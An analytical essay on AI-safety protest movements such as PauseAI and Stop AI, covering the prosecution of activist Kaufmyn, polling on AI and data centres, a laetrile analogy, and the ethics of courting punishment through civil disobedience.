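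But the London march was far larger than a PauseAI protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. One of Pull the Plug's founders, Frieda Lurken, also co-founded Extinction Rebellion. The marchers included illustrators who said AI companies were stealing their work, and people worried about extinction or data centres' water use. A coalition like this could bring a defendant more supporters, though many of them may care little about the danger that led the defendant to break the law.

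### Public concern about AI

Opposition to data centres gives the movement a much larger pool of potential supporters, though they are not yet members of anything. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a lower figure for new data centres in general, but opposition in its surveys rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were opposed.

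Views of AI itself are also more negative than positive. In the same Annenberg survey, taken in June and July, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade and 18% a positive one. These views had hardly changed since the previous survey, unlike opinion on data centres. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from the previous April, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

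Many people also support the policies that moderates want. In an October 2025 poll, 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, according to a digest of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The poll was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and is PauseAI's largest single funder, so the result needs some caution, but independent research is consistent with it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a seven-country survey experiment that people on average preferred rules that favoured safety over innovation.

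However, AI matters less to people than these figures might suggest. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but still far below the shares for jobs and the cost of living. Most respondents also used AI at least once a day. People who dislike data centres may therefore still use chatbots daily and have no interest in what happens to Stop AI.

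Public concern therefore gives moderates an opportunity, but it doesn't make people sympathetic to radicals. Most Dutch people wanted fossil fuel subsidies to end but opposed the blockade against them. If extinction is the worry about AI that least moves the public to act, a defendant who talks about jobs or surveillance may win more support than one who talks about the end of humanity. Kaufmyn talked about all three from jail.

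### Whether moderates defend the accused

Moderates can condemn both the act and the sentence, so they don't have to choose between disowning the radicals and defending them. Max Tegmark came close to this when he objected to Kaufmyn's jailing without arguing that people should chain doors. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which places him close to the moderates.

Elmore's comments were much less friendly, but they were about the two founders and came two months before Kaufmyn's conviction. Connor Leahy said nothing about Kaufmyn on Democracy Now!, which was a safe choice for a group that briefs lawmakers but did nothing to persuade viewers that the punishment was unjust.

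Stop AI has also distanced itself from its own radicals, saying in April 2026 that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Yet Reichstadter spoke at the group's press conference on the first day of Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group. This makes it harder for the public to tell which activists represent which groups.

### Expert witnesses and the laetrile parallel

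The prosecutions of laetrile doctors depended on a technical dispute that the defendants' movement eventually lost. Kaufmyn's planned necessity defence also depended on a technical claim, that AI might soon cause human extinction. If the parallel held, scientists would test that claim and reject it, and the activists' movement would lose most of its energy.

AI protesters have more expert support than laetrile's supporters had. Most of the medical profession thought laetrile worthless, whereas Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn. In 2023 Altman and Dario Amodei joined leading scientists in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, according to Fortune (2026). A company can't easily dismiss a protester as a crank when its own chief executive has said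 similar things. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* raises the question of whether we shouldn't expect people who take such warnings seriously to "(non-violently) freak out".

Expert support helps the defendants less than it seems to, because the experts agree with them about the danger but not necessarily about the chain. According to ynet, the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Altman favors addressing the danger through the democratic process, however slow and messy. Platformer replies that OpenAI has fought lawmakers' attempts to regulate AI, including a California safety bill. That is a fair complaint about OpenAI, but citizens can still vote, lobby and march.

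Scientists also cannot settle the question with anything like a clinical trial, so the movement is protected from the sudden defeat that laetrile's supporters suffered but cannot win a decisive victory either. If the few years in which Kaufmyn feared extinction pass without a catastrophe, many people will think she was wrong, even though a risk can be real without coming true. A serious accident could instead make her look far-sighted.

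AI protesters also have arguments that don't depend on the disputed claim about extinction, just as the laetrile campaign's appeal to freedom of choice didn't depend on whether laetrile worked. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is absurd may still believe that the public should have a say in what AI companies build, or that a week in jail is too much for sitting in a doorway.

### The best case for a reversal and the best case against

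The most favourable case would resemble Kaufmyn's, but with more publicity. A retired teacher harms no one and goes to jail, a famous scientist testifies for her, and the head of the company she protested against has warned of the same danger. Moderate groups criticise the sentence without endorsing the act. The blockade of an empty office did little damage, so there is less harm to overcome. If *d* is 0.5 instead of 2 and half the audience hears of the punishment, 43% would have to find it unjust, compared with 86% before. These figures are still invented, but 43% is at least imaginable for a peaceful defendant.

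Even this case assumes that people who feel sorry for the teacher will think better of PauseAI or ControlAI, which no study has shown for any movement. People might sympathize only with the teacher, or their sympathy might make her group look less extreme, so that the moderates benefit less from the contrast.

Violence makes a reversal much harder. Few people are likely to think it unjust to prosecute someone for throwing a firebomb at a family's home. Such an attack also probably does the movement more harm, and each hearing puts the attack back in the news. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, says Moreno-Gama's online record suggests that he progressed from an interest in AI safety to endorsing martyrdom. It also found a limited but notable amount of online support for him. That support could hurt moderates more than silence would, because it suggests to outsiders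 that part of the movement approves.

Critics can then use the violence against people who had nothing to do with it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating people who want to destroy technology with people who want to regulate or pause it. The two views are compatible, since a warning can be sincere and lawful and still have a bad effect on an unstable listener. But Weiss-Blatt's argument also implies that, if talk of extinction is itself to blame, the AI executives who signed the 2023 statement share the responsibility.

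A prosecution for violence could still help moderates if it convinces the public that the attacker acted alone and that peaceful groups had rejected him. Elmore expects people to distinguish between activists more easily as they learn about AI. For now, many Americans don't recognise Altman's name, so they probably can't tell PauseAI from Stop AI.

On balance, the argument that prosecution deepens the harm is stronger when activists made threats or used violence. For peaceful lawbreaking, prosecution has most likely had very little effect so far in either direction, because the sentence was short and few people seem to have noticed it.

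### The ethics of courting punishment

Even if jail helped the cause, some people would object to activists who seek it for publicity. Such activists take up the time of police officers, jurors and judges to send a message they could have put on a leaflet. They also gain an interest in being treated badly, because a small fine from a fair-minded judge wouldn't cause the outrage they need. This leaves them in the unpleasant position of hoping that their own government will behave unjustly.

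The civil disobedience tradition treats accepting punishment as evidence of sincerity. In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King argued that a person who breaks an unjust law openly, and accepts prison in order to arouse the community's conscience, shows the highest respect for law. The philosopher John Rawls later treated willingness to accept the legal consequences as a sign that protesters are faithful to the law in general even while they break a particular one. Anyone can say without risk that AI may kill everyone, so listeners have more reason to believe someone who will go to jail for saying it.

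Holdo goes further and asks whether citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt. He cites Jürgen Habermas, who considered civil disobedience important for keeping a democracy alive, and Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption forces people to confront things they have a motive to ignore. Her argument fits a danger that people prefer not to think about, but the message tests suggest that making people think about extinction does not make them want to act.

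Holdo also writes that scholars of democracy have never seriously disputed that protest is indispensable. That may be true of marches and petitions, but it does not settle when protesters may break the law. King was resisting laws and court orders that denied black people equal rights, whereas Kaufmyn did not object to the law of trespass and broke it to draw attention to something else. Rawls allowed for such indirect disobedience, but it needs a further justification, because a society could not function if everyone with an urgent cause locked other people's doors.

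The reply works best for an activist who is peaceful, open about her purpose and willing to accept whatever sentence she gets. Kaufmyn largely fits, since she said beforehand that she would accept the consequences. Her plan to challenge the stay-away order is mostly consistent with that, because a person can accept punishment and still appeal. The tradition doesn't justify throwing a firebomb at night, and it is less help to organisers who need other people to be arrested. A retired teacher can decide to spend a week in jail at little risk to her career, but it is harder to justify urging a student to do the same when a conviction could keep him from getting his first job.
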